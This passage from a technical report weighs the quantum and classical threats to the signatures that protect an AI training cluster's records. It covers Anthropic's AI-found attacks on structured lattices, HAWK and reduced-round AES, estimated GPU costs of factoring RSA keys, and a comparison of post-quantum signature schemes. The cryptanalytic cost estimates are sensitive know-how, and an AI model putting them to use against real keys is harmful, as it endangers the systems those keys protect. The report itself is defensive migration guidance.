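| secp256k1 | Trapped ions | 20,000 | 26 days | Häner and colleagues |

The rows don't form a single downward trend, because they cover different machines, some built from cat qubits and others from atoms. The smaller totals depend on parts that nobody has combined at scale. Two designs for the same hardware can also differ widely. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) uses about five times as many atoms as the 102,000 in Cain and colleagues' design for the same key. Companies with a stake in the hardware produced most of the lowest figures. All nine members of Cain's team list the company Oratomic as an affiliation.

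### What this means for a training cluster

The keys that GPUs and security chips use to sign attestations, and the keys that verify firmware, often use the P-256 curve or the larger P-384. Google's proof concerns secp256k1, but the team expects its method to need about 4.5 logical qubits per bit on other curves of this general type. Breaking P-256 should therefore take about as many logical qubits as breaking secp256k1.

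P-384 is much stronger against ordinary computers, which would need about 2¹⁹² steps to break it instead of 2¹²⁸, or 18 billion billion times as many. The longer key adds little protection against a quantum computer. By Google's rule, an attack would need about 1,730 logical qubits instead of about 1,150. The number of gates grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so it would rise about 3.4 times, lengthening an attack from 18–23 minutes to 60–80 minutes. The July circuit would grow from 835 logical qubits to about 1,200.

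Summaries of the EUROCRYPT paper often give 1,494 logical qubits for P-384, alongside the wrong figure for P-256. In the corrected figures, 32 extra bits add 95 qubits, which would put P-384 closer to 1,570. With either number, P-384 would not delay an attacker for long once quantum computers of this kind exist, so moving from P-256 to P-384 to gain time against them is mostly wasted effort.

Quantum computers would probably break both curves before RSA-2048. By Google's and Gidney's figures, breaking RSA-2048 takes about 70 times as many Toffoli gates and about twice as many physical qubits as breaking a 256-bit curve. Ranking keys for replacement by their strength against ordinary computers will therefore give elliptic-curve keys too low a priority.

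The difference between 20 minutes and 26 days matters much less for AI training infrastructure and audits than for Bitcoin, where a thief may have to forge a payment before the network records the real one. A GPU maker's public key stays in use for as long as the machines do, so even a slow quantum computer would have plenty of time to break it. The job scheduler's tokens may expire within minutes, but the key that signs them usually lasts for months.

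An attacker would also need to break only a few keys. Breaking all 16,000 GPU keys in the example run would take 438 years at ten days each. But they all depend on the key at the top of the maker's certificate chain, which would take only ten days to break if it uses P-256, or perhaps five weeks if it uses P-384. The first owners of such a machine would probably use it on keys of this kind.

### The best machines so far

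In March 2026, Cain and colleagues reported that the most advanced quantum processors had a few hundred physical qubits. Google's attack needs about a thousand times as many, all working together with error rates no worse than today's.

Experimenters have held 6,100 neutral atoms in one array, about a quarter of the 26,000 in the ten-day design, but they performed no computation with them. The largest fault-tolerant experiments, which keep errors under control while they compute, used up to 500 atoms. Accurate two-atom operations have worked only in regions of a few hundred atoms because they need intense laser light. The ten-day estimate assumes one round of error checks per millisecond, while a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds per round. At that speed, the attack would take weeks.

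As of July 2026, the record for logical qubits was about 96, set that January by QuEra, which builds neutral-atom computers. This figure comes from Ivezic, who runs a quantum security consultancy and warns against comparing it directly with the 835 logical qubits in the newest circuit. Besides being about nine times too few, those 96 qubits make too many errors for a long computation. The 835-qubit attack needs about 1.7 billion Toffoli gates in a row. Nobody has shown a machine that can supply these gates fast enough, decode errors as they occur and keep running for days while replacing lost atoms.

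Company plans are more ambitious. IonQ's roadmap calls for 20,000 physical and 1,600 logical qubits by 2028, according to the newsletter inbitcoinwetrust, in *The Quantum Clock Just Jumped Forward*. That matches the number of physical qubits in its own attack estimate. The newsletter doubts that the company will have a working attack by then, and the roadmap is weak evidence because nobody has built the machine yet.

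### The sceptics' case

Sceptics point to quantum computers' factoring record. Experimenters used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012. Many claims about larger numbers since then relied on numbers chosen to be easy, or on circuits simplified with knowledge of the answer. In 2025, Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus illustrated this by reproducing the published records with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog. Sceptics argue that if the machines were approaching 2,048-bit numbers, the records should have risen in 14 years. The falling estimates describe only what a machine would need if someone built it.

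The last point is correct, but the factoring records are a poor measure of progress. Even small problems need error correction. By Google's rule of 4.5 logical qubits per bit, breaking a 32-bit elliptic curve takes about 144 logical qubits, 1.5 times the record number. A laboratory improving its error correction therefore can't factor anything impressive until late in the process. After that, a 256-bit curve needs only eight times as many logical qubits as a 32-bit one, though several hundred times as many gates.

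*Brace for impact* (2025) sets out a series of increasingly hard elliptic-curve challenges for tracking progress. Babbush and colleagues reject using such challenges as a warning system. They expect progress to come in jumps as engineers overcome successive obstacles to scaling, and think little time may pass between the first 32-bit break and the first 256-bit one. The leading groups may also stop publishing as they get close. Waiting for a public break of a 32-bit curve before starting to replace keys could therefore leave too little time to finish.

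This reply explains why the lack of factoring records shouldn't reassure anyone, but it isn't evidence that a quantum computer able to forge signatures is near. Obstacles to scaling can delay a technology for decades as easily as they can be overcome all at once. The error rates of logical qubits and the number of Toffoli gates a machine can perform before it fails are better measures of progress than the size of the numbers it factors.

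### What specialists expect

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, regularly asks quantum specialists when they expect a machine that can break RSA-2048 within a day. The 32 specialists in its 2024 survey answered in ranges, which put the average probability of such a machine within ten years between about a fifth and a third. The survey predates the 2025 and 2026 estimates, so the same specialists might give higher figures now.

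Google has set a target of 2029 for its own migration, which is more cautious than that average might suggest. Babbush and colleagues argue for hurrying because the attack needs fewer and fewer computing resources while the hardware improves, replacing keys takes years, and the first capable machine may not be announced. Google builds quantum computers, so it is better informed than most but also has an interest in presenting them as powerful.

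Gidney, who works there too, doesn't expect a sufficiently large machine by 2030. He still wants the old algorithms phased out from 2030 on, because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". His argument applies more strongly to training records and hardware than to most other uses of signatures. The estimated probability of a fifth to a third is for a ten-year period, almost exactly as long as the record of the example run has to remain trustworthy. Firmware keys don't have to last as long but are slower to replace, so the operator can't wait for the forecasts to become more certain.

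## Attacks found with AI models and attacks by ordinary computers

Most developers who replace their elliptic-curve keys will switch to ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key exchange. Both rely on structured lattices, which are grids of points with extra algebraic regularity. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which included a quantum attack on some structured ones. Two days later, US agencies warned of unspecified discoveries by AI companies. Ordinary computers, including the GPUs in a training cluster, can now break some old RSA keys.

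### A quantum attack on structured lattices

ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on the difficulty of a problem known as learning with errors. The owner of a key picks a secret list of small numbers *s*, a table of random numbers *A* and a list of small random errors *e*, and publishes *A* together with

t = As + e

where every result is a remainder after division by a fixed number. Without the errors, anyone could recover *s* with school algebra. With them, the attacker has to find a lattice point close to *t* in hundreds of dimensions, and the time this takes with the usual methods grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

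A secret of 512 numbers would need a table of 262,144 entries. To save space, the designers treat the numbers as coefficients of polynomials and set xⁿ = −1. Multiplying by *x* then shifts each coefficient one place to the right and moves the last one to the front with its sign changed. With n = 4, the row (5, 1, 0, 2) becomes (−2, 5, 1, 0). One row therefore determines a block of *n* rows. The number *n* is the ring degree, and the number of polynomials in the secret is the rank, *k*. In ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, n = 256 and k = 2, so four rows of 256 numbers replace the full table. Cryptographers call grids with this pattern module lattices.

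The most practical attacks ignore the pattern and treat the lattice as if it had none, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Anthropic's algorithm, which the company produced with unreleased versions of its model Claude, exploits it. A panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry examined the claim. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out less important factors, as

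n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays the same, this is "quasi-polynomial" in *n*, which means that it grows far more slowly than an exponential.

If every hidden constant and poly(*k*) is set to one, the attack takes 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps at *n* = 256, 2⁸¹ at *n* = 512 and 2¹⁰⁰ at *n* = 1,024. An attack that takes 2ⁿ steps would need 2²⁵⁶, 2⁵¹² and 2¹⁰²⁴ steps at the same sizes. Raising *n* would therefore give a designer much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

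### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA are not broken

At n = 256, the attack would need far more than 2⁶⁴ operations, because that figure leaves out enormous constants. The review group used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, would not come close to breaking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards.

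Older attacks on ML-KEM-512 need far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations the new method requires, though still far more than anyone can perform. NIST intended ML-KEM-512 to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which takes around 2¹⁴³ elementary operations on an ordinary computer.

Larger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA should still be much harder to break with the new attack than smaller ones. ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 use two, three and four polynomials, each with 256 coefficients, and ML-DSA also grows by adding polynomials of the same size. The number of polynomials, or rank *k*, appears in the exponent of the attack's running time, so if poly(*k*) were *k*², doubling the rank would quadruple the exponent.

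Unlike ML-DSA, FN-DSA, another lattice signature scheme that NIST has chosen, gains strength by raising the degree *n*, from 512 in its smaller version to 1,024 in its larger one. The new attack has its advantage at large *n*. Ryan considers both degrees much too small for the attack to matter, but designers choosing between the two schemes now have slightly more reason to prefer ML-DSA.

None of this proves that the standards will last. The Cryptography Incident Review Group considers it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future and leaves open whether they will make real systems easier to break. To match the older attacks on ML-KEM-512, researchers would have to bring the exponent down from more than 1,000 to roughly 140. A 22-fold saving, like the one that shrank the quantum machine needed for RSA, would take fewer than five off the exponent. A practical attack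 would probably need another new idea. Claude has just helped produce one, though, and another could appear during the ten years that a training record signed this year has to last.

For now, the group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using hybrid schemes and the highest security level each application can support. Delay would leave systems on RSA and elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. Ryan advises operators who already use ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing, because hurriedly changing keys or settings is more likely to cause a mistake than to prevent an attack. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reaches the same judgement about present-day connections in *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026).

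### How far to trust the lattice results

Nobody can test a quantum attack of this size by running it. "You can't just use a machine and check it," Ryan told The Wall Street Journal in *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. Researchers have to rely on the proof, and earlier proofs in this field have failed. In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm for learning with errors, and other researchers found a faulty step within about a week. In August 2026, Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s helped inspire Shor's algorithm, posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem. Three researchers answered with a theorem that appears to rule out his approach, though Simon has since revised the draft.

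Anthropic's papers have better support than either of those drafts had at first. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the company also published its main claims in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This can rule out gaps in the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one the paper describes. The computing resources needed to attack ML-KEM-512 come from a separate estimate.

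*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the other three papers strengthen confidence in unstructured lattices, a slower alternative that may be harder to attack. These lattices have no repeating pattern for an attacker to exploit, but the lack of a pattern also means they need larger keys. Anthropic also told the reviewers that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The review group treats the findings as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices can withstand quantum computers.

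A failed search for attacks is stronger evidence that a system is secure if the searchers tried hard. In Anthropic's earlier work on AES, Claude concluded in its first runs that there was nothing easy to find, but in later runs it found a better attack on the same cipher. The review group has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they spent on each. Outsiders need those details to judge how thorough a search was.

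### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

The AES result is one of two that Anthropic announced in July 2026, both found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. The other concerns HAWK, a candidate for a future NIST signature standard. HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates in NIST's third round of extra signature schemes (The Hacker News, 2026).

HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to find the hidden transformation that connects two descriptions of the same lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that an unusual symmetry of the lattice, a way of moving it onto itself, would help an attacker find that transformation, but they hadn't shown whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude found one and verified an attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher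 had a background in theoretical computer science but didn't specialize in lattices.

The attack cut the expected work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK-256 exists only for researchers to attack. The versions meant for use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to double in size to regain the intended strength, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers reviewed the findings and withdrew the scheme that month, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026). Their decision is stronger evidence that the attack works than Anthropic's own account. The weakness doesn't affect ML-DSA, and no training cluster depended on HAWK.

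AES scrambles each 16-byte block of data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to measure the safety margin. AES-128 has ten rounds. Anthropic's attack works on a seven-round version and uses an established method, which stores partial results in a huge table and looks them up later. At one stage, earlier attacks of this kind had to try 256 possible values before each lookup. The model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker can skip the guessing. Computing this fingerprint takes extra work, but after further adjustments the attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

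The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing under one key. All 2,400 checkpoints of the example run contain fewer than 2⁵⁰ blocks, and an attacker would have chosen none of them. The full AES-128 has three more rounds than the version attacked, and AES-256, which the example run uses, has seven more. The result gives no reason to change how the hosts encrypt checkpoints.

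The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They could check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovered the key. If AI models keep producing attacks faster than people can check them, an operator may have to decide whether to replace an algorithm while experts still disagree about the danger.

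Anthropic also found small improvements, less than tenfold, in attacks on the hash functions SHA-1, which was already unsafe, and Poseidon, which is common in zero-knowledge proofs. Poseidon is much newer than SHA-256 and has been studied less, so an auditor who plans to rely on proofs that use it should watch for further results.

The same model also found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, which are a more immediate danger to a training cluster than any of these attacks. A host that checks firmware signatures with faulty code may accept a forgery even though the algorithm is sound. The operator can usually fix this by updating the library, if the inventory shows which machines use it.

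### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

An attack on ML-DSA that ran on ordinary computers would be worse than a quantum one, because nobody would have to build a new machine first. In 2022, an attack that also ran on ordinary computers broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum key exchange in NIST's selection process. It took about an hour on a laptop.

In 2026, researchers used OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to derive attacks of this general type on structured lattices. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver has to set *n* variables to true or false so that they satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Better methods exist, but their running time still grows exponentially, and according to the hypothesis this is unavoidable. Refuting it requires an algorithm whose exponent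 grows more slowly than *n*.

Even a correct refutation wouldn't make such puzzles easy at practical sizes. For example, a hypothetical algorithm that took 2^(100n/log n) steps would disprove the hypothesis, because its exponent would grow more slowly than *n*. But it would beat the simple search only for puzzles with more than 2¹⁰⁰ variables, so it wouldn't threaten any key.

In a footnote to its statement, the Cryptography Incident Review Group calls OpenAI's result a refutation, without qualification, and describes the resulting lattice attacks as "slightly subexponential". This wording suggests that the group accepts the proof, but a passing mention isn't a review, so designers should treat both the refutation and the attacks as provisional. The group also describes the best earlier attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA as far beyond practical reach. It knew of the new classical attacks when it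 wrote the statement, so it evidently didn't consider them an urgent danger.

### Factoring RSA keys with a training cluster

RSA keys get weaker even without new theory, because attackers have access to more and more computing power. In 2020, the factoring record was an 829-bit number. Factoring RSA-896, an 896-bit number, took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs in September 2026. The total was about 30 GPU-years, or an average of about 1,100 GPUs in use at a time.

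The best method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the target. To factor 91, for example, note that 10² − 3² = 91, so 91 = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For a large number, the computers first collect a vast set of partial relations, a task that they can easily divide among themselves. They then solve an enormous system of equations to combine the relations into two squares. The leading term of the running time for a number *N* is

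exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives e^56.7 for 896 bits and e^60.1 for 1,024 bits, a ratio of about 30. For 2,048 bits it gives e^81.0, which is about 35 billion times the work of RSA-896. Scaling up the 30 GPU-years gives these estimates for the 16,000 GPUs of the example cluster:

| Key length | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years | Time on 16,000 GPUs |
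|---|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 | 16 hours |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 | 3 weeks |
| 1,536 bits | 3 million | 90 million | 5,600 years |
| 2,048 bits | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 66 million years |

The formula ignores smaller terms and the growing need for memory. The equation-solving step is also harder to spread over many machines than the first step, though the fast network of a training cluster helps. The real time for 1,024 bits could therefore be several times longer than three weeks. For 2,048 bits, even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the computation would still take 66,000 years.

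A large training cluster can therefore threaten 1,024-bit RSA keys, but not RSA-2048. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the 900 GPU-years would cost about $16 million. Few criminals would spend that much to read one company's traffic, but a government might spend it to break a key that verifies firmware for every server of a particular model.

NIST stopped approving 1,024-bit RSA for new signatures after 2013, but such keys can remain in old management controllers and other devices that nobody has updated. The inventory should record the length of every RSA key as well as its type. The operator should replace any 1,024-bit key at once, using RSA-2048 if the device accepts nothing newer. If the key is fixed in the chip, the operator should remove the device from the cluster's management network.

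### The rumours about RSA-2048

In late November 2026, claims spread online that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. The Guardian reported on 28 November that leading AI companies were holding back significant findings in cryptography. *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (Thoughtworks, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk helped spread the claims and that the journal *Nature* asked whether AI had just broken internet encryption.

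The papers that Anthropic published two days later don't deal with RSA or elliptic curves. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* traces the rumours to the lattice results. This is plausible, because Anthropic had sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, and people briefed on the work told The Wall Street Journal that it was discussed that month at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As the news spread, people could easily have mistaken a theoretical attack on the new standards for a real attack on the old ones.

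Nobody has published a break of RSA-2048. Someone who had one could prove it without revealing the method by publishing the two factors of the 2,048-bit number in the factoring challenge that included RSA-896. Anyone could check them with a single multiplication. As Thoughtworks argues, the disruption from a public break would already be unmistakable, but a government or company that wanted to keep its method secret wouldn't publish the factors, so their absence doesn't rule out a secret break.

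### The warnings of 2 December

The lattice papers seemed to explain the rumours until 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a warning. It said leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports. The agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" and told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI*.

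The NSA, the White House cyber office and CISA signed a second, calmer statement the same day, summarised in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread" threat. They also expected AI models with such abilities to reach criminals and hostile states. They didn't name the affected systems.

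Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare and four other technology companies backed the call to upgrade. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that the companies couldn't yet give all the details. On 3 December, the British government and Germany's cyber agency were among those that saw no immediate threat. By 4 December, nobody had made the details public.

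The two American statements are compatible, because an attack that works today but costs millions of dollars per key isn't widespread, and one that will work on many systems in two years isn't immediate. Prince wrote after Anthropic had published its lattice papers, so he was probably referring to something else.

Both the government and the companies urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so they are unlikely to have just learned of a practical attack on those two algorithms. A new weakness in RSA or elliptic curves would fit the advice better, as would faults in widely used software or an attack limited to short keys such as 1,024-bit RSA. The public evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and it doesn't support the claim that RSA-2048 has been broken.

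The developer of the example run can't put a probability on an attack that nobody has described. But if ordinary computers can break RSA-2048 or P-256, the developer can no longer use forecasts about quantum hardware to estimate how long its signatures will remain reliable. An undisclosed attack could already let someone forge a signature on the training record. This is another reason to send the auditor the Merkle root of the existing checkpoints now, through a channel that both sides can later prove they used.

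## Choosing replacement algorithms

NIST has finished three post-quantum standards and is working on more. ML-KEM and HQC can replace Diffie–Hellman for key exchange. ML-DSA, SLH-DSA, FN-DSA and two older schemes, LMS and XMSS, can replace RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. The best choice for each job depends on how long the protection has to last and how much extra data and computing time the system can handle. The training record needs the longest-lasting protection and can also handle the most extra data and computing time.

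### ML-KEM and HQC

In ML-KEM, one machine creates a key pair and sends the public key to the other. The second machine uses that key to encrypt a random 32-byte secret and sends back the ciphertext. The first machine recovers the secret with its private key, so both share it. To learn the secret, an eavesdropper would have to solve the lattice problem behind the recent Anthropic papers.

HQC exchanges messages in the same way but relies on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled transmission. The sender encodes the secret and adds many errors. The owner of the private key can cancel most of them and repair the rest, while anyone else has to decode what looks like random noise. HQC doesn't use lattices, but its codes also have algebraic structure, in the form of a repeating pattern that keeps the keys short.

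| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext (bytes) | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 (elliptic curve) | 32 | 32 | In wide use; a quantum computer would break it |
| ML-KEM-512 | 800 | 768 | Standard since 2024 (FIPS 203) |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 1,088 | Same |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 | 1,568 | Same |
| HQC, smallest version | about 2,200 | about 4,400 | Selected in March 2025; no final standard |
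| HQC, largest version | about 7,200 | about 14,400 | Same |

ML-KEM takes tens of microseconds on a server processor, about as long as X25519. HQC is slower, and NIST intends it only as a fallback in case ML-KEM proves vulnerable, according to MeriTalk's *NIST adds HQC as fifth algorithm for post quantum encryption*. SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm* reports that NIST planned to publish a draft HQC standard in early 2026 and the final version in 2027. For now, ML-KEM is NIST's only finished standard for post-quantum key exchange.

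### The signature schemes compared

NIST made ML-DSA its main signature standard and SLH-DSA a backup based on different mathematics. The sizes in the table below come from the specifications. Most of the times come from Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*, which gives them as multiples of the time ML-DSA-44 takes for the same task.

| Scheme | Mathematical basis | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signing time | Verification time | Status at the end of 2026 |
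|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | Elliptic curve | 96 | 96 | – | – | In wide use; a quantum computer would break it |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattice | 1,312 | 2,420 | 1 | 1 | Standard since 2024 (FIPS 204) |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattice | 2,592 | 4,627 | about 2 | about 2 | Same |
| FN-DSA-512 | Structured lattice | 897 | 666 | 3 | 0.7 | In development (FIPS 206) |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash | 32 | 7,856 | 14,000 | 40 | Standard since 2024 (FIPS 205) |
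| SLH-DSA-128f | Hash | 32 | 17,088 | 720 | 110 | Same |
| SLH-DSA-128-24 | Hash | 32 | 3,856 | 7,000,000 | 4 | Draft, April 2026 |
| LMS, 24-byte hashes | Hash | 48 | 1,112 | 2.9 | 8.4 | Approved since 2020 (SP 800-208) |
| XMSS, 32-byte hashes | Hash | 68 | 2,820 | – | – | Same |

FN-DSA has the smallest signatures of the post-quantum schemes in the table. Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* describes how the signer turns a file's hash into a target point and uses a nearby lattice point as the signature. Finding a close enough point requires the private key. The calculation uses floating-point arithmetic, whose running time can vary with the numbers, so someone who measures it might learn about the key. Akamai's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* quotes the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg's advice that "the best approach to using FN-DSA is to not". NIST had not yet released a public draft of the standard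 when wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization* appeared. The training record doesn't need such small signatures, so its developer can leave FN-DSA out.

### How a hash-based signature works

Leslie Lamport described the simplest hash-based signature in the 1970s. The signer draws 512 random values, a pair for each bit of a SHA-256 hash, and publishes the hash of each value. To sign a checkpoint, the signer computes its 256-bit hash and reveals one value from each pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The auditor hashes the 256 revealed values and compares the results with the published list. To sign a different file, a forger would have to run the hash function backwards to find values the signer never revealed, or find another file with the same hash.

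Each key is safe for only one signature. After four signatures on different files, the signer has revealed both values in about 224 of the 256 pairs. A forger then needs a file whose hash has the right bits in the other 32 positions, which a laptop could find in minutes by trying small variations of the file.

Newer schemes shorten the signature with hash chains. The signer hashes a random value 255 times and publishes the last result. To sign a byte with the value 200, the signer reveals the result after 200 hashes, and the auditor hashes it 55 more times to reach the published value. A forger could hash the revealed result once more to turn the 200 into a 201. To prevent this, the signer also signs a checksum that falls whenever a byte rises. The forger would then have to lower the checksum too, which would mean running a chain backwards. The 256 pairs are replaced by 34 chains.

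LMS and XMSS collect many of these one-time keys in a Merkle tree, whose root serves as the public key. A tree with 20 levels holds 1,048,576 keys, and each signature contains one set of chain values and the 20 hashes that connect its leaf to the root. The signer has to record which leaves have been used, because using one twice could allow forgeries. Cryptographers call the two schemes stateful because they require this record.

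SLH-DSA needs no such record. In SLH-DSA-128s, the small version, the signer picks one of 2⁶³ leaves unpredictably for each signature. No computer could build the whole tree, so it is divided into seven layers of small trees, and the signer builds only those it needs. The trees in each layer sign the roots of the trees in the layer below. If two signatures happen to use the same leaf, they remain safe because the scheme at the bottom uses keys that can each sign several files. A signature contains 491 values of 16 bytes each, 7,856 bytes in total. Signing is slow because it takes about two million hash computations. Sixteen bytes per value are enough because a forger has to match particular values, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, rather than find any two matching hashes.

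### Why the record can rely on hashes alone

The Merkle tree over the 2,400 checkpoints already depends on SHA-256, so signing its root with SLH-DSA adds no other mathematical assumption. An attack on SHA-256 strong enough to forge these signatures would almost certainly also let the developer swap checkpoints, which would make the record worthless under any signature scheme.

ML-DSA adds an assumption about lattices with a repeating pattern. Its public key has the form *t* = *As* + *e*, as in ML-KEM. A signature is a list of small numbers that satisfies an equation involving *A*, *t* and the hash of the file. The holder of the secret *s* can produce such a list quickly, and cryptographers believe nobody else can. This belief could prove false even if SHA-256 remained sound. ML-DSA also uses a hash function, so someone could forge signatures if either the lattice assumption or the hash function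 failed.

Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that the recent lattice attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA. Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. But the company says the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). That is a reason not to rely on ML-DSA alone for the training record.

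### The size of 2,400 signatures

If the developer signs each checkpoint separately, the total size of the signatures is:

| Scheme | One signature | 2,400 signatures |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 0.23 MB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 11 MB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 19 MB |

The checkpoints take up 13.6 petabytes, about 700 million times as much as the SLH-DSA signatures. Even with SLH-DSA-256s, the small variant at the highest security level, the signatures would take up only 71 MB.

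Signing is also fast enough. On a server processor that takes a typical 0.1 milliseconds to make an ML-DSA-44 signature, an SLH-DSA-128s signature would take 1.4 seconds. All 2,400 signatures over the 100 days would take under an hour on one core. The draft variant SLH-DSA-128-24 halves the signature size and makes verification ten times faster, but each signature would take about 12 minutes to make. NIST intends it for keys that sign fewer than 2²⁴ files (about 17 million), such as firmware keys.

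The developer can therefore use SLH-DSA for the training record with almost no overhead. A developer that must follow the NSA's rules for national security systems also needs ML-DSA-87, and can attach both signatures to each checkpoint, which takes 30 MB in total.

Size and speed matter more elsewhere in the cluster. A job scheduler may attach a signed token to every request, and many web servers reject request headers longer than about 8 kilobytes. An SLH-DSA-128s signature takes up about 10.5 kilobytes as text, which is too long, but an ML-DSA-87 signature takes up only about 6.2. Signing each of a billion training documents with SLH-DSA-128s would take 7.9 terabytes of storage and 44 years on one core, so the developer should sign only the root of a Merkle tree over the documents. Security chips and firmware loaders have little memory, which is one reason LMS is popular for firmware.

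### Joining two algorithms

A hybrid scheme is supposed to stay secure as long as either of its algorithms does. Whether it succeeds depends on how the engineers join them. A sound hybrid key exchange feeds both secrets and the messages that produced them into a single hash-based function:

key = KDF(secret₁ ‖ secret₂ ‖ messages)

When a key is computed from two secrets, each exchanged using a different algorithm, an attacker who has broken one algorithm knows only one of the secrets and still can't compute the key. A careless design might instead encrypt half of the data under each secret, so that breaking either algorithm exposes half of a checkpoint. Leaving the exchanged messages out of the key calculation can let an attacker alter one exchange unnoticed. Both algorithms may also fail together if they take their random numbers from the same faulty generator.

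The most likely fault is that one machine doesn't offer ML-KEM and the other falls back to X25519 alone. This is also the hardest fault to notice, because the connection works normally and nobody gets a warning. Public web servers have to allow this fallback to support old browsers, but the developer controls both ends of the line between its data centres and can refuse any connection that isn't hybrid. Cloudflare (2026) says more generally in its April roadmap that adding post-quantum algorithms is not enough while the old ones remain switched on.

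A pair of signatures protects a record only if the verifier requires both. If it accepts either one, an attacker needs to forge only the weaker signature. An attacker may also delete one signature and present the other as an ordinary single signature, which older software will accept.

A composite signature prevents this by treating the two signatures as one. *Two Signatures, One Certificate* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes a new internet standard, RFC 10073, which combines ML-DSA with RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme in one key and one signature. Both algorithms sign the file's hash together with a label that names the combination, so neither half is valid alone. But there are 18 combinations for signed messages, and the signer and verifier have to support the same one. Akamai reports that the maintainers of several prominent programs have no interest in composite signatures.

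RFC 10073 also pairs ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature, which is a poor choice for a ten-year record because a quantum computer would break that signature and leave only ML-DSA. Pairing ML-DSA with FN-DSA wouldn't help much, since both use structured lattices. SLH-DSA is a better choice. The developer can produce the ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signatures separately, include both public keys in the data that each key signs, and agree with the auditor in advance that a record is valid only if both signatures verify.

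### The dispute over hybrids

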